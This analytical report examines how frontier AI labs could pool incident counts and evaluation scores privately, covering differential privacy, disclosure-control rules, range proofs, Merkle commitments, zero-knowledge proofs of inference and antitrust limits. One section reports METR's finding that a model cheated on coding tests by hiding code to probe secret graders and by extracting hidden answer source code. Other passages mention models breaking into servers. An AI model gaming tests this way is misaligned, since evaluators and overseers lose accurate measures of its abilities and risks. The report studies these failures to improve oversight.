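NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information is in a dataset. In a pool of evaluation results, the "individual" could be a lab or a single incident, and the choice greatly affects how much noise must be added.

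Suppose the six labs had 600 incidents between them. Adding or removing one incident changes the total by 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, about 0.2% of the total, is enough to hide it. An error that small is negligible, but it would stop readers from telling whether the total included a particular break-in, which might matter to the company whose server the model entered.

Noise of 1.4 wouldn't protect the lab. If one lab had 150 incidents instead of 50, the total would be 100 higher, which is too large a difference for the noise to hide. In the formal definition, the factor for a change of 100 incidents is *e*¹⁰⁰, which is no protection. The other five labs could still subtract their own counts from the total and get the sixth's to within a few incidents. If they also knew how many tests the sixth lab had run, they could calculate its failure rate, which is probably what it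 most wanted to hide.

The phone system that Gascón and Raykova describe doesn't face this choice because it has millions of devices. Noise large enough to hide everything one phone sends can still be tiny compared with the total.

### How statistical offices protect small groups

Statistical offices have long had to publish totals for industries with only a few companies. They usually assume that the person trying to work out a company's figure from the total is a well-informed competitor, an assumption that fits AI labs well.

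The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors. According to *Magnitude tabular data*, the usual minimum is three, because if there are only two companies, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. An office that fears collusion can raise the minimum to two more than the number of companies it expects to collude. Six labs are therefore enough if four collude, but not if five do. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) uses a minimum of five, taken from a 1947 law. Six labs would meet that minimum, but the four labs with 12 incidents would not.

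A minimum number of contributors doesn't help if one is much larger than the rest. Under a dominance rule, a total is unsafe if its *n* largest contributions make up more than *k*% of it. If *n* is 1, the rule can pass an unsafe total. The handbook gives an example with a total of 100,000 and two largest contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. If *k* is 90, this total passes because the largest contribution is only half of it. But the second company can subtract its own figure from the total and conclude that the first contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

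The handbook therefore prefers the *p*% rule, which is based on what the second-largest contributor can work out about the largest. A total is unsafe if the remainder after subtracting the two largest contributions is less than *p*% of the largest. The UK guidance uses 10% in its formula. For the four labs, the remainder is 12 − 7 − 3 = 2, or 29% of C's count, so the total passes.

Six labs may pass or fail depending on how uneven they are. Suppose they had 60 incidents in total:

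| Counts of the six labs | Left after the two largest | As a share of the largest | Under the 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 | 28 | 140% | Safe |
| 45, 12, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 7% | Unsafe |

In both cases, the lab with 12 incidents learns that the others had 48 between them. In the second case, 48 is a good estimate of the largest lab's count, but the lab with 12 can only use it if it knows that one rival had nearly all of those 48. In the first case, if the lab with 12 could already guess the combined count of the four smallest contributors to within 5%, it could work out the largest lab's count to within 7%. The total in the first case would fail the handbook's version of the rule that accounts for such prior knowledge.

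Labs would have trouble copying these rules. A statistical office reads every company's figure before it decides what to publish, but in secure aggregation nobody can see every lab's figure. The servers would have to find the two largest figures without revealing them, which they could do quickly for six labs with general multi-party computation. But if they then withheld the total, everyone would know that one lab had dominated it. According to the handbook, it is also essential to keep the value of *p* secret, but labs that inspect the protocol's code would know it.

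The same problem affects yes/no counts. The labs could agree to withhold any count of zero, one, five or six, but if few models have crossed the threshold, withholding the count suggests that it was zero or one.

### A thesis on small pools

Companies that pool secret data about cyberattacks have the same problem as AI labs. MIT researchers developed SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), which lets companies calculate joint statistics from encrypted figures. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT master's thesis by Magrefty, showed that these statistics reveal sensitive information about individual companies. Andrew Lo, one of the thesis advisers, had co-written the 2011 paper claiming that nobody could reverse-engineer such figures.

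Magrefty used linear programming, which finds the smallest and largest values a hidden number could have, given what is already known. The statistical handbook uses it on a small table with four figures missing but all row and column totals given. One of the missing figures must lie between 3 and 6. An attacker could apply the same method to a pool's published totals and anything the labs had disclosed elsewhere.

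The thesis argues that existing privacy methods are inadequate for small datasets and proposes two new ones. The first turns a whole number into yes/no questions, which each company answers with a randomized response. For an incident count, one question might be whether a lab had more than two incidents. With ε = 1, a lab would answer truthfully 73% of the time and falsely 27%. Even if its five rivals pooled what they knew, they couldn't tell whether its answer was true. The labs know the average rate of false answers, so they can correct the total for it.

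With randomized response, each lab adds its own noise, so the labs don't have to trust anyone else to add it. But noise added separately by six labs makes the total less accurate than noise added once. For a single yes/no question, the corrected count would have a standard deviation of about 2.4, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise. If the labs asked two questions about each count and still wanted a combined ε of 1, the standard deviation with randomized response would be nearly 5 for each question.

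The second method groups similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster. If the four labs' counts were split into a cluster of 0, 2 and 3 and a cluster containing only 7, the second cluster's statistics would reveal C's exact count, though not its name. If each cluster needed at least three members, six labs could form at most two clusters.

Magrefty concludes that the two methods balance privacy with usefulness and show that private computation on small datasets is feasible. That may be true for a pool of several dozen companies. With six labs, randomized response has the same problem as other noise, and the clusters would be so small that each lab would learn a good deal about the others in its cluster.

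### What each remedy buys

Labs may accept some of these inferences. If C wants to know whether 7 incidents is unusual, it has to learn something about the other labs, so a pool that revealed nothing about its members would be useless to them. UK law similarly lets statistical offices publish a figure that exposes a company if the company consents in writing. In European foreign trade statistics, offices protect only companies that ask for it, because the normal rules would have removed too much of the data and there had long been few serious complaints.

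A hub that publishes a total of 12 reveals just as much as a protocol that publishes the same total. But a hub could instead tell C privately that its count was the highest, without giving anyone a total. It can also apply the statisticians' rules, because it sees the numbers. A program in an enclave could do both.

The easiest remedy is to publish one total per period for a fixed group of labs and never recalculate it for a smaller group. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) describes a similar safeguard for devices, in which servers release a sum only if enough reports have arrived. With six labs, the threshold would have to be all six. This prevents anyone from isolating a lab by comparing two totals for the same period, but it also lets one absent lab delay the total for the rest. Each lab can still subtract its own number from the total to learn the sum of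 the others.

The labs could also send the total only to a government institute. The institute would have no count of its own to subtract, so it would have all 455 possibilities for the four labs to consider, instead of C's 21. But C wouldn't find out that it had a problem unless the institute told it.

Rounding the total protects privacy more than one might expect. If the four labs round to the nearest ten, they publish 10, which could stand for any total from 5 to 14. C now has to consider 120 possible combinations of the other labs' counts instead of 21, but it still knows that it had more incidents than the average of the others. If A, B and C collude, they can tell only that D had between 0 and 4 incidents.

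The labs could ask only whether at least two of them have crossed a danger threshold. If each had a one-in-five chance of having crossed and the answer is "no", an outsider's estimate for any particular lab falls from 20% to 10%. An exact count of zero would lower it to 0%. A lab that has crossed alone still learns that no other lab has, but a lab below the threshold gets most of the warning it wanted.

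Coarse questions protect labs only if nobody can ask them repeatedly. A lab that reran the calculation with different false entries could find the exact count by seeing when the answer changed.

More contributors would help most. With 20 labs instead of six, and the same one-in-five chance of crossing, the probability that some lab learns every other lab's answer falls from 66% to about 7%. Noise also shrinks as contributors are added, but slowly. An average of scores between 0 and 100 would need 71 contributors before noise with ε = 1 had a standard deviation of two points. There are far fewer frontier labs than that, and adding smaller developers wouldn't do much to hide results on dangerous capabilities, because rivals could already guess that the smaller developers' models hadn't crossed the threshold.

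## Whether the pooled results are true and comparable

When labs add noise to a total, they know how large the resulting error is likely to be, but they have no such estimate for errors in the numbers that other labs enter. A protocol that hides a lab's count from its rivals also hides typing mistakes, odd ways of counting and lies. A hub's staff can look for all of these if the lab lets them read the records behind the number.

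Suppose that C, one of the four labs with 3, 0, 7 and 2 incidents, enters 2 instead of 7. The published total falls from 12 to 7. A subtracts its own 3 and concludes that the other labs averaged 1.3 incidents each, less than half its own count. In fact they averaged 3, the same as A. C can still find the other labs' true total of 5 by subtracting the 2 it entered from the published 7.

C entered a 2, which is false but possible. A lab could also enter an impossible number, or honestly report a number that it measured differently from the other labs. These three problems need different remedies.

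### What range proofs stop

An impossible entry can distort the total without making it look suspicious. The four labs calculate modulo 100, so if D enters 95 instead of 2, the total comes to 105, which is 5 modulo 100. Entering 95 has the same effect as entering −5, which cancels five of the other labs' incidents.

A range proof lets a lab show that a hidden number lies between agreed limits. Labs can build one from the check in Prio, which splits entries among servers and tests whether a hidden entry is 0 or 1. The lab writes its count in binary, so that 7 becomes 0111, and splits each of the four digits among the servers. Without seeing the count, the servers check that every digit is 0 or 1, then multiply the digits by 8, 4, 2 and 1 and add them up. Four binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 15. To enforce a limit of 10, the lab does the same for 10 minus its count. This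 fails if the count is 11 or more, because the difference is then negative and four digits can't represent it.

D couldn't enter 95 under this rule, and a lab that typed 70 instead of 7 would find out immediately. Similar proofs can show that a lab's numbers are consistent with each other, for instance that it doesn't report more incidents than runs. But C could still enter 2 instead of 7, because the rule allows both.

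### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates of the model's time horizon from one set of tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

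METR detected more cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, but that removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

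Suppose OpenAI entered one of these figures in a pool with five other labs, whose models had time horizons of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mean of six | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 11.9 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 21.8 | 15.8 | 13 |
| Success | 270 hours | 55 | 19.7 | 13 |

The lab at 14 hours would think it was slightly ahead of the mean under the first rule and far behind it under the last, although no model had changed. It couldn't rely on a confidence interval to show how much the rule matters, because METR's interval for the 11.3-hour figure runs from 5 to 40 hours and excludes both of the other estimates.

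The labs could limit the damage by choosing a different average. The median barely moves, but it requires general multi-party computation. The geometric mean moves more, but secure aggregation can compute it if each lab enters the logarithm of its figure. The labs could also enter a figure for each scoring rule and publish three means. But if only one lab's model had cheated, anyone could work out from the gaps between the means how much cheating had raised that model's score.

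### What a shared test would have to fix

To make their results comparable, the labs would have to do more than agree on how to score cheating. METR believes that the prompts in the testing software and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. The labs would also have to be equally good at catching cheating, since a lab that misses half of its model's cheating will count that half as success.

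ISED's guidance lists what evaluators should report about a test. A pool would have to settle most of that list before anyone ran the test:

- the questions, their languages, and the formula for the score
- the model that grades the answers, its version and prompt, and how many of its grades people check
- the version of the tested model, its settings, and any standing instructions it receives
- how to report uncertainty.

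A difference in graders alone can make equal models look different. Suppose two labs' models each refuse 90 of 100 dangerous requests. If one lab's grader mistakes a tenth of the refusals for compliance, that lab will report 81 refusals, while the other, whose grader makes no mistakes, will report 90. The labs would also have to say whether they tested with safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version with the safeguards removed.

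Incidents need a shared definition too. One lab might count GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code as an unauthorized action, while another might record it only as a failed test question.

If labs choose the rules after seeing their results, they can mislead others without entering a false number. A lab could enter 11.3 hours to make its model look less dangerous or 270 hours to impress investors, and it could defend either choice.

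A detailed specification also makes the test easier to game, as ISED warns. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier that an evaluator will score only on how many true cases it catches. If its developers know this, they can raise the score by making it flag more of everything. Similarly, a lab could improve its model's refusal rate on dangerous requests by training it to refuse harmless ones as well. Keeping some questions secret would help, but then the labs couldn't run the whole test themselves. ISED suggests that impartial third parties hold the secret questions and run that part.

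### Why a lab might enter a false number

In a private pool, a lab has little reason to understate its incidents. Nobody can trace its count back to it, so a high number won't embarrass it, and its only gain from lying would be to mislead rivals about how they compare.

Publishing the total can give a lab a reason to lie, especially if regulators use it. If a regulator planned to impose new rules whenever the labs had more than 10 incidents between them, lab C could prevent that by entering 2 instead of its true count of 7. The other labs would share the benefit while C alone risked getting caught, so C would have less incentive to lie than if it reported under its own name. But the lab with the most incidents can lower the total most, and it probably has the most to fear from new rules.

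Sometimes a lab would gain by overstating. If a regulator inspected C and compared its 7 incidents with the pool's average, C would want that average to be high, and could raise it by reporting more than 7 to the pool. A lab that has crossed a danger threshold might instead answer "no" to hide its lead, and its rivals would miss a warning to prepare their own safeguards.

Companies have cheated on tests that decided whether they could sell a product. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling cars whose software recognized an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls at other times. Bucknall and colleagues compare this case to AI evaluations, and point out that AI developers wouldn't need such software because they usually know when a test is taking place and keep control of the model. They could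 give evaluators one version and customers another. They might do so because the version that tests best may be less useful commercially.

Most labs could keep an incident count low without going that far. The count depends on how many records staff search and how carefully they look. Anthropic, for example, found a fourth incident only after its first report. A lab that fears a high count can search less, which is probably how most understatement would happen.

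### An evaluator who signs each number

The most direct remedy is for an outside evaluator to check a lab's records and sign its count before it enters the pool. The servers must check the signature without seeing the count, which is easy if the lab splits the count into pieces. C splits its 7 into 61 and 46. C's evaluator compares the count with the records, confirms that the pieces add up to 7 modulo 100, and signs each piece separately. Each server accepts its piece only if the signature is valid.

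The signature also has to cover the lab's name, the period and the server that should receive the piece. Otherwise C could combine one signed piece from this quarter with one from last quarter and submit a count that no evaluator had approved.

How much the signature proves depends on how closely the evaluator looked. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. A signature today would therefore mainly mean that the evaluator found nothing wrong in what the lab chose to show. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so the signature should include the model version and an expiry date.

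The lab also mustn't be able to suppress a number it dislikes. METR and OpenAI had an understanding that the company would review the June post only for confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under similar terms, a lab that scored badly one quarter could withhold its evaluator's number and leave the pool until its results improved. The evaluator should therefore have the right to send the signed pieces to the servers itself.

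### Sealed records and random inspection

Checking every record each quarter would be expensive. A lab could instead publish a short string that commits it to the contents of its records without revealing them. An inspector could later open a random sample.

The lab adds a secret random string to each record before hashing it, so that nobody can identify a record by guessing its contents. It then hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats the process with the results until one hash is left, which it publishes. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To open one of 40,000 records, the lab shows the inspector the record, its random string and 16 other hashes, which the inspector uses to recompute the final hash. If the lab has altered the record since publishing that hash, the two won't match. The lab also has to commit in the same way to the count it enters in the pool, or it could enter one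 number and show the inspector another.

Suppose a lab had 30 incidents in 40,000 runs, labeled 27 of them harmless, and entered only the other 3 in the pool. An inspector who opened 1,000 random runs would have about an even chance of finding at least one of the 27. Opening about 4,200 would raise that chance to 95%. Real incidents may be much rarer. Anthropic's first report gave six affected runs among 141,006. If a lab hid six runs among that many, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Inspectors would do better to run their own search program over all the committed records on the lab's computers and read what it flags.

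Inspectors can't recover records that the lab left out before committing to its data. METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's data when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and a commitment made at that point would have covered only the incomplete data. Labs could commit to numbered records every day, before they know which ones will matter, so that inspectors could notice a missing number.

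A checker can use the same idea to test whether an answer came from a given model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which the operator commits to the intermediate values of the model's calculation and then reveals a sample of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. But the operator must also reveal the weights associated with the sampled values, so a lab would presumably allow this only with a checker it trusted.

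### Proving a score without showing the model

Labs may be able to prove their test scores without letting anyone read their secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement would be that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on certain questions.

South, Camuto and colleagues built such a system in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their software turns a model into a long list of arithmetic relations. The lab runs the test as usual and then proves, for each answer, that the relations hold for its secret weights. It can also combine the answers into a score and prove that the score is correct without revealing them. A customer who doubts that the lab still uses the same model can pick an answer she received and demand a proof with the same hash. In a pool, a lab could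 in principle prove that the hidden number it enters is its score, without revealing the score either.

Their method took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, to prove a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, which is far too slow for real models. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. By November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, had proved 4,096 tokens from a model more than 100,000 times larger than theirs in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Solberg also describes zkLLM, zkGPT (from 2025), and Anthropic's FlashProve, which appeared in the same month as *Sable*.

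| System | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

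These systems ran on different hardware and didn't all prove the same thing. By default, FlashProve checks only one token in every 1,024, according to Solberg, who built a competing system. The reported times also aren't equally well documented. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions a 2025 preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model but describes no experimental setup.

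At Sable's speed, proving 100 questions and answers of 1,000 tokens each would take roughly 40 minutes and cost about $1.60. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On one standard text, that version picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, so a proven score belongs to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

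Even with a perfect proof, labs could still dispute a result. South and colleagues concede that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A lab could prove the score of a model weaker than its best, or of one trained on the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues note that the lab sees the whole test in this design, which makes such training easy. Ruling it out would require proofs about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops these but reports results only for models of up to 13 billion parameters. An enclave can instead attest to a score, which takes much less computation, though *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as mathematically stronger.

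These proofs don't help with incident counts, because they can show how a model answered given questions but not that the lab kept all its records or that a login to a certain server was unauthorized. Results from tests like METR's are also difficult to prove, because a coding task involves running other programs, which the proof would have to cover too.

### A trusted party who sees one lab

Evaluators and inspectors have to read a lab's secrets, which secure aggregation was supposed to make unnecessary. A skeptic could reasonably ask why the labs shouldn't use a hub instead.

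Using a separate evaluator for each lab convincingly answers the worry about secrecy, because each evaluator reads only one lab's records. A careless evaluator could leak only that lab's count, whereas a careless hub could leak all of them. A lab also might not have to give anyone new access. METR's staff at Anthropic already have nearly an employee's access, so asking them to sign a count would expose little that they can't already see.

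It addresses the worry about truth less convincingly, because five labs would have to rely on an evaluator that the sixth had chosen and might be paying. The labs could agree on a list of acceptable evaluators and assign them at random, but someone would still have to make sure the evaluators on it were trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program and a body that audits the auditors.

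Six evaluators might also count incidents differently. A single evaluator working for all six labs would count consistently, but it would know every lab's number and so would effectively be a hub. METR is already partly in this position, since it has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Perhaps the evaluators could meet before each count to settle borderline cases, describing them without names or technical details. They would then apply the same definition without learning each other's totals. They might also spot a shared cause, such as a contractor's mistake.

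## Whether rival labs would take part: earlier encrypted pools and competition law

Checking the labs' numbers matters only if the labs agree to supply them. A hub can ask questions and read transcripts, which a protocol can't, so the best argument for a protocol is that it would bring in labs, or results, that a hub would never get. If every lab willing to use a protocol would also trust a hub, choosing the protocol would mean giving up a lot of scrutiny for better protection against leaks.

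Several rivals already accept a hub for some purposes. Six labs take part in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, and four let METR read confidential material. The question is whether a cryptographic protocol would lead these labs to contribute results they now hold back, such as a full count of incidents, and whether it would lead a lab outside the Forum, such as SpaceXAI, to join any sharing arrangement.

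Nobody seems to have offered AI labs the chance to join an encrypted pool, but organizations in other fields have joined them. Some of those pools collected data on cyberattacks, which embarrass a company about as much as incidents embarrass a lab.

### Six companies and 49 incidents

SCRAM, the MIT system whose published statistics Magrefty later found too revealing, was piloted with real companies in 2020 to learn which security failures cost them the most money. Companies seldom share such details because they worry about their public image and about revealing their security to competitors, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*.

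Each company entered which defenses it used, what it had lost to attacks over two years, and which defenses had failed in each case. The companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. The researchers said they chose large companies because such companies could spare staff to help design the questions and collect the data, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

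SCRAM uses threshold homomorphic encryption, according to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard. "Threshold" means several parties must cooperate to decrypt anything, and in SCRAM every participant had to. The companies encrypted their data and sent it to a central server, which added it up in encrypted form. Each company then used its own key to help decrypt the total.

Decrypting anything in SCRAM required every company's key. Even if the server's operator had conspired with all the companies but one, they couldn't have read the last company's data as long as it refused to unlock anything except the result. This requirement also gave every company a veto. If one had lost its key, or had withheld it because its lawyers became worried after the upload, nobody would have seen the result. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues avoids this problem by letting the remaining participants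 finish if one drops out. A lab's lawyers might still prefer SCRAM's veto, although they would have to decide whether to use it before seeing the result.

Published accounts differ on the size of the pilot. MIT News reports seven companies, 50 incidents and a list of nearly 200 security measures. *SCRAM*, the research paper on the pilot (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020), reports six companies, 49 incidents and 171 measures. The paper's figures are more reliable, and a later paper from the same project also reports six companies. The seventh company may have dropped out between recruitment and the final computation, since Help Net Security reports only that the researchers recruited seven.

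Bad data may be the reason, as *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one of the companies formatted its data wrongly. A hub's staff could have corrected the file, but in an encrypted pool, a column of losses shifted one place to the right would be added to the wrong totals. The prototype could also only count and add, and it was laborious to use because people had to enter the data on computers cut off from any network.

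Adding was enough to produce some useful findings. Three kinds of failure had each cost the companies a combined total of over $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorized ports (network connections that should have been closed), and keeping poor records of system activity. The finding about ports was the most surprising, because every company had said it blocked such ports.

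Labs could look for the same kind of contradiction. Each could enter a 1 if it cuts off internet access in its cyber tests, along with the number of test runs in which a model got online anyway. If the totals came to six labs and 11 runs, all six would learn that a safeguard they thought they had was failing somewhere. The total number of incidents alone wouldn't show this. The labs would need to think of the question beforehand, but "which of your safeguards failed?" is much easier to anticipate than "did a contractor leave the internet on?"

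The researchers said that many of the companies they approached were interested but "wanted to see the results of the first computation before contributing their own data". These companies were offered the same mathematical guarantee as the six that took part, so the guarantee wasn't enough by itself to persuade them. They may have doubted that the results would be useful, or they may have wanted to see how much the results gave away.

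MIT could work around such hesitation because there are hundreds of large companies to ask, but there are only about six frontier labs. If two of them wait, the first pool will have four members, and its results will be less useful and reveal more about each member than the results of a six-member pool would.

### 83 towns and 25 firms

SCRAM's later rounds drew more participants. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) used it to collect data from 83 municipalities on their defenses, attacks and losses. Weitzner, one of the researchers, puts the number at 84 in the slides *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (2024). In the slides, a municipality with average security has a 1.6% chance of an incident each year and an average loss of $157,688 per incident, for an expected loss of about $2,500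 a year. Municipalities rated themselves 84 out of 100 for backing up their data but 14 for checking their security teams' work.

That is useful for a town's budget, and it shows that dozens of organizations can use such a system. It is weaker evidence that rivals would, because a town whose weak defenses are exposed may fear attackers and angry voters, but it won't lose customers to the next town.

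A round with 25 large American firms in one industry, described in *Mind the Gap*, comes closer to the labs' situation. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues recruited the firms through an organization that the industry uses to share information about cyber threats. Each firm rated itself on 22 security measures and reported every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost it more than $5,000. For each incident, it could name up to five measures that had failed.

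The researchers had also partly dealt with the formatting problem by having the software check each file before a firm could upload it. Such a check can catch a missing column but not a misunderstanding of the question. Reynolds and colleagues also acknowledge that self-reported ratings and losses make the results less precise.

The firms had very few incidents. The paper gives an average risk of $9,280 per firm per year and an average loss of $145,000 per incident, which implies 0.064 incidents per firm per year, or about four across all 25 firms over two and a half years. From this data the researchers forecast that a firm with security 30% below the average would lose about $779,000 in an incident. They admit that the method needs "a bit of art mixed with science", and with so little data they must have relied heavily on judgment. Labs that pooled only serious incidents would also have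 too little data to forecast losses without relying on judgment.

The firms were surprised that the losses were so small. Several suggested that the pool had attracted the firms with the best security, and Reynolds and his co-authors think this is likely. A voluntary pool of labs could be skewed in the same way. If the most careful labs joined and the most careless one stayed out, a member with an ordinary record might wrongly conclude that its record was unusually bad.

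The paper doesn't name the organization that recruited the firms, because the results are sensitive. Encryption protected each firm's numbers, but the combined results could still embarrass the industry. Leaving the industry unnamed wouldn't protect AI labs, because everyone would know which companies a pool of frontier AI results described.

This pool is the most relevant of these to the choice between a hub and a protocol. The firms already belonged to an information-sharing organization, which is a kind of hub, and they used the protocol for losses and weaknesses that, according to Reynolds and colleagues, companies had thought too sensitive to share. Members of the Frontier Model Forum might likewise agree to pool incident counts through a protocol while withholding them from the Forum's staff. But the researchers don't report asking the 25 firms whether they would have given their organization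 the same numbers in readable form.

### Boston's wages and the banks' loans

People have used multi-party computation on business secrets since at least 2008, when Danish sugar-beet farmers traded production contracts in an encrypted auction. A better comparison for labs is a study of Boston's gender pay gap. Boston University built the system for the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers. About 70 employers contributed payroll data in 2016, and more than 110 in 2017.

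Pay data, like incident data, could help someone sue the organization that supplied it. The employers' lawyers therefore had to understand the method, so the researchers chose one simple enough to explain to them. Like Prio, it split each figure into two random-looking pieces and gave each to a different party. The council published averages across all the employers, broken down by gender, race and type of job.

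It is hard to say how much the encryption contributed to that turnout. The employers had signed a public compact with the city promising to contribute, so some may have joined mainly because the mayor asked and their peers agreed. A government could put similar pressure on labs, and that pressure would work as well for a hub as for an encrypted protocol.

Without such pressure, banks don't appear to have adopted encrypted pools of their risk data. Abbe and colleagues predicted in 2011 that once someone set up such a pool, the benefits would so clearly exceed the costs that it would spread through the industry "in short order". They also expected banks to join to advertise their good practices. Reynolds and colleagues list several later uses of such cryptography, including a system that matches banks' inventories of assets, but no index of the industry's combined risks.

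One possible reason is that regulators found an easier way to get the information. Abbe and his co-authors note that before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, even AIG and Lehman Brothers didn't have to report their borrowing and other critical risks to any regulator. A regulator that can order each bank to hand over its figures has less use for a protocol that reveals only the total, and the banks have less reason to build one.

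The paper's example of voluntary sharing also undermines its case for cryptography. Since 2001, dealers in credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) had given confidential prices to the company Markit, which made anonymized data available to them and to the public. Abbe and colleagues attribute Markit's popularity to the promise that all customers would get the same data at the same time. But Markit was a trusted hub, so its success suggests that rivals will share confidential data unencrypted if they want the combined data enough and nobody gets it first.

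### Who would join one pool and refuse the other

None of these projects compared a protocol with a hub. Their reports describe organizations that joined an encrypted pool, and we don't know which of them would have refused a hub. SCRAM's creators said that companies had often declined to share their losses through a third party for fear of leaks. That is plausible, but they were explaining why their alternative was needed, and their claim doesn't establish how many of those companies would have shared their losses through a protocol.

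A lab could refuse a hub but accept a protocol if it mainly fears the hub's staff or hackers who might break into it. Many other objections apply to both. A lab may fear what regulators will do with the total, or dislike having to search its records for incidents. Some labs might prefer a hub, because their lawyers have signed hundreds of confidentiality agreements but have probably never approved a cryptographic protocol.

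The Forum could easily find out whether labs would take part by asking each one privately which kinds of result it would give to a hub, to a protocol, to both or to neither. If even that seemed too revealing, the labs could count the answers with secure aggregation.

Any of them might also object that rivals shouldn't exchange information at all. Cryptography can only partly answer this objection, because competition law covers what rivals learn and agree to as well as who reads the raw data.

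### What US competition law forbids

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn some of these agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

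Rivals can harm competition by exchanging information, even if they don't agree on a price. If every company in a market knows what its rivals charge and plan to sell, each can raise its prices with less fear that the others will undercut it. Pooled statistics are less useful for this purpose, especially if they are old and combine data from many companies.

American regulators once turned that idea into numerical conditions. In 1996 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, described a "safety zone" for hospitals and doctors who exchanged information about prices and costs. The agencies said they wouldn't normally challenge an exchange that met the conditions. An exchange that didn't meet them wasn't necessarily illegal, but it didn't have that assurance. Lawyers in other industries also used the conditions as a guide.

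| Old condition | Could a pool of six labs meet it? |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the exchange | Yes, if an outside body runs the server |
| The data are more than three months old | Yes, but too late for urgent warnings |
| At least five participants contribute to each figure | Yes, unless two labs leave |
| No participant accounts for more than 25% of a figure | Only if the labs' numbers are fairly even |
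| Nobody can identify one participant's data from the figures | Doubtful |

The first condition would rule out the simplest form of secure aggregation, in which the labs exchange masks and add up the messages among themselves. This is a little odd, because the labs would learn no more from one another's messages than from a total calculated by a third party. But they could meet the condition as worded by having a university run the computation, as the companies in SCRAM did.

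The three-month delay would matter more. Under this rule, a lab couldn't have entered an incident from mid-July 2026 until mid-October. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly disclosed their break-ins by the end of July, so the pool would have been slower than the labs' own announcements. The delay would do less harm to a quarterly comparison of failure rates.

The 25% limit is strict for a small group of labs. With six labs, the average share of a total is about 17%, so no lab could have more than one and a half times the average number of incidents. Suppose the labs had 20, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 incidents. The statisticians' 10% rule would allow them to publish the total of 60, but the lab with 20 accounts for a third of it, so the total would have fallen outside the safety zone. A yes/no count could also exceed the limit, because if two labs had crossed a danger threshold, each would account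 for half of the count.

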